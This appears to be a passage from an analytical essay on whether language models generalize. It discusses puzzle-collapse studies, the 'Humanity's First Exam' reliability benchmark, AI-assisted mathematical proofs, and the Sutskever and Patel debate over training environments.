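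All the River Crossing puzzles used had a solution. The model reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat that holds four, but did worst with four or five pairs in a boat that holds three. This is probably because a four-person boat allows a simple routine. One pair stays in the boat and ferries the other 99 across, one pair at a time, in 99 trips over and 98 back. Every actor is always with their own agent, so the routine is safe for any number of pairs. With a three-person boat, the solver has to search for a sequence that works. A bigger puzzle of the same form can therefore be much easier than a small one, and the web is unlikely to contain many worked solutions for 100 pairs.

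By April 2026, stronger models could solve larger puzzles but still failed on harder ones. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, each with five or more levels of difficulty, without fine-tuning the models. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level 6, while most of the others failed from level 3 onward. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 of the Rubik's Cube. Every model failed at level 5 of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs.

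No model was best at everything, and Utsho and colleagues conclude that progress on one kind of puzzle does not carry over to others. That is a reasonable guess, but they compared finished models from different companies. To test it, they would have to train one model on one kind of puzzle and measure whether it also improved on the others.

They also treat an abrupt fall in accuracy as a sign that a model relies on pattern matching, because they assume real reasoning would get worse gradually. But by their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move produces a steep fall. Their "collapse" category also includes answers that were cut off when the model ran out of tokens or that the checking program could not read, so some of Lawsen's objections apply here too.

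Language models handle long procedures better when they share the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of models that completed more than a million steps without a mistake, about as many as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle requires with 20 disks. The researchers built it because a single model would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in a procedure that long.

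None of these puzzle experiments includes the leading models of late 2026, so the original collapse is best treated as a finding about the models of early 2025. It probably came from both accumulated errors and real difficulty keeping track of a large puzzle.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on November 24, contains 544 prompts that most people would find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

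The prompts come in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them in several ways:

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
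| Family solved when four tries are allowed | 100% |
| Family solved only if every try at every variation is correct | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the strictest measure. Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers correctly on all four tries at each of four prompts, or 16 times in total. If mistakes occurred at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass about 61% of families (0.97^16). The best models passed many more, and a typical one failed only 14%, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of families where they seem to have particular weaknesses. If all of a typical top model's mistakes fell within the 14% of families it failed, it would be wrong there about one time in five.

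In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues gave each candidate question four times to each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong and the failure was surprising. The models would have made far fewer mistakes on a random sample of easy questions, so the scores do not measure how often they fail on easy questions in general.

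The filter was not very strict, though. If all five models answer a question correctly 99% of the time, there is still an 18% chance that at least one of their 20 answers is wrong and the question qualifies. Some questions may therefore have qualified because of a rare mistake rather than a lasting weakness.

### Inconsistency and unfamiliarity

Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of wrong answers to mistakes about position, direction or a path through the picture, and 23% to miscounted objects. Only 58% of the prompts include an image, so images accounted for a disproportionate share of the errors. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. If a model misreads the picture at the start, a longer chain of reasoning still starts from the wrong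 facts. Training on more varied reasoning problems in text would probably not fix that either.

Humanity's First Exam also can't show that models fail because a problem is unfamiliar, since it doesn't compare problems that resemble a model's training data with problems that don't. And when a model answers the same question correctly three times and wrongly the fourth, a difference in familiarity can't explain the error, because the question is the same each time.

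The variations within a family change the question slightly, but the strictest measure combines the effect of these changes with that of repeated attempts. One way to separate the two is to compare how often a model gets a single prompt right four times in a row with how often it gets the whole family right. If it got the whole family right less often than the extra attempts alone could explain, the small changes would be causing some of the failures.

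Silent groups in GRPO could help explain why occasional mistakes survive so much training. At 97% accuracy, about 78% of groups of eight answers are silent, so training has little effect on the last few mistakes unless developers look for the questions that cause them. But nobody outside the companies knows how they train on such questions.

The remaining mistakes still matter in practice. An agent that is right 97% of the time at each step and cannot recover from a mistake has less than a 50% chance of completing a 23-step task.

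### Open problems in mathematics

The same generation of models has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt in May 2026. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the pattern of the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In their introduction, Kelly and colleagues also cite a reported formalization of a broader statement, the generalized Riemann hypothesis, in the proof checker Lean.

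These results are strong evidence against the idea that a reasoning model can only repeat solutions it has practised. An open problem has no published solution, so the training data could not have included one. The early-2025 models that lost track of eight disks are also a poor guide to the systems that wrote these proofs. In the OMEGA experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model scored close to zero on problems that needed a new method, but that result clearly doesn't hold for every model trained by reinforcement learning.

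It is harder to judge how far the proofs were from the training data. A new theorem can come from combining known techniques in a way nobody had tried, which would resemble the experiments where models combined separately learned skills, though at a much higher level. Mathematics is also among the easiest subjects for developers to generate problems and check answers in, so the models have probably practiced it more than almost anything else. A proof in number theory is therefore weak evidence that the same model can handle an unfamiliar company's accounts.

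The two kinds of evidence also use opposite standards of success. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, and Lean can reject all the wrong ones. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt would find a proof within 5,000 attempts about 99% of the time. By contrast, a model that answers every easy question correctly 99% of the time would still fail about 15% of the families in Humanity's First Exam. So a model can prove famous theorems and still sometimes miscount mugs. Repeated attempts can't explain every mathematical success, however, since OpenAI's model needed only one.

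People also hear much more about the open problems that models solve than about the ones they fail to solve. To estimate how well a model handles new mathematics, researchers would need to fix a list of problems in advance and record every attempt.

### Ten thousand hours of competitive programming

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company SSI, thinks weak generalization is the central problem with current models. He argued this in a November 2025 interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, starting from the puzzle that models do very well on hard tests but can struggle to fix a bug. When a user asks for a fix, the model may introduce a second bug, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

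He thinks that when developers choose what a new model should practise in reinforcement learning, they take inspiration from the tests on which they want it to look good. He also says the models generalize "dramatically worse than people", so this practice doesn't improve everything else they do, and test scores rise faster than usefulness.

Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorizes all the techniques. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever considers models an extreme version of the first student, since developers collect every competitive programming problem they can find and generate more like them.

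The analogy describes homogeneous data well, but it doesn't show that the extra practice is harmful. The second student did well after a hundredth of the work, so was presumably more talented to begin with. When Patel asked what this student had that the first did not, Sutskever called it the "it" factor and did not explain it. A fair comparison would give the same student 10,000 hours of practice, either in one activity or divided among many. Zeng and colleagues did roughly this with small models, and the models trained on more kinds of problem did better on new ones.

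Sutskever's comparison with people is better supported. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without a program scoring each attempt. He accepts that evolution may explain this, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from far less data than models do, and evolution can't have prepared them for either. He infers that people have a better way of learning, and believes that machines could have one too. He said he had ideas about how to do this but could not discuss them.

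The mathematical results of 2026 do not refute this argument, which was about how much training a model needs. Sutskever's first student, the one who practised heavily, might well win prizes. But the results do weaken any version of the argument in which heavy practice leads only to success on tests, because nobody could have built a training environment from the answer to a problem that was still unsolved.

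### Whether enough environments would cover what matters

During the interview, Patel offered Sutskever two ways to see the problem of a model that is superb at coding competitions but lacks judgement about real software. One was that "you should expand the suite of environments" to include building good applications. The other was that you should find a way of learning that carries over from one environment to the next.

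The strongest version of the reply does not require models to learn as people do. Many jobs use the same tools and basic skills, such as searching a database or checking a calculation. A company can train a model on these once and then run as many copies as it likes, whereas every person has to learn them separately. If models can also combine practised skills in new ways, as they did with string functions, then the training environments only need to cover the skills that tasks have in common, rather than every task. DeepSeek-AI and MiniMax train their agents on large collections of simulated tasks, which makes most sense if something like this is true.

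Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, agrees that it makes sense to train models in advance to use browsers and other common tools, but he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel replies that it would not be worth building a new training set for the way each laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a human worker learns such things on the job.

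He also sees the spending on environments as evidence. Companies would not pay to have models practise with Excel, he argues, if they expected the models to learn new software on their own soon. Sun and colleagues, who ran the OMEGA experiments, object to patching failures with data because of a similar suspicion. His inference from the spending is weaker than it looks, because practising a common tool in advance could be cheaper than learning it on the job, even for a model that learns quickly.

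According to Patel, some of the people he argues with reply instead that developers only need to cover the skills of an AI researcher, because automated researchers could then work out how to make models learn as people do. Patel finds this very implausible because he doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. AI's help in proving the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 160 years, weakens this doubt. But researchers can't verify a new learning method in Lean. They would have to train models with it and see whether the models learned better, which is slower and more expensive than checking a proof.

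The disagreement is about whether a model needs fewer new environments for each new type of work as its training becomes more varied. If each new type needs as much dedicated practice as the last, developers will never catch up with Patel's laboratories. If the amount needed keeps falling, the model is learning something that carries over. A developer could measure this by keeping a series of unrelated workplaces out of training and recording how much practice each new model needs to reach the same standard in them. The companies with the data for such a test have not published one.
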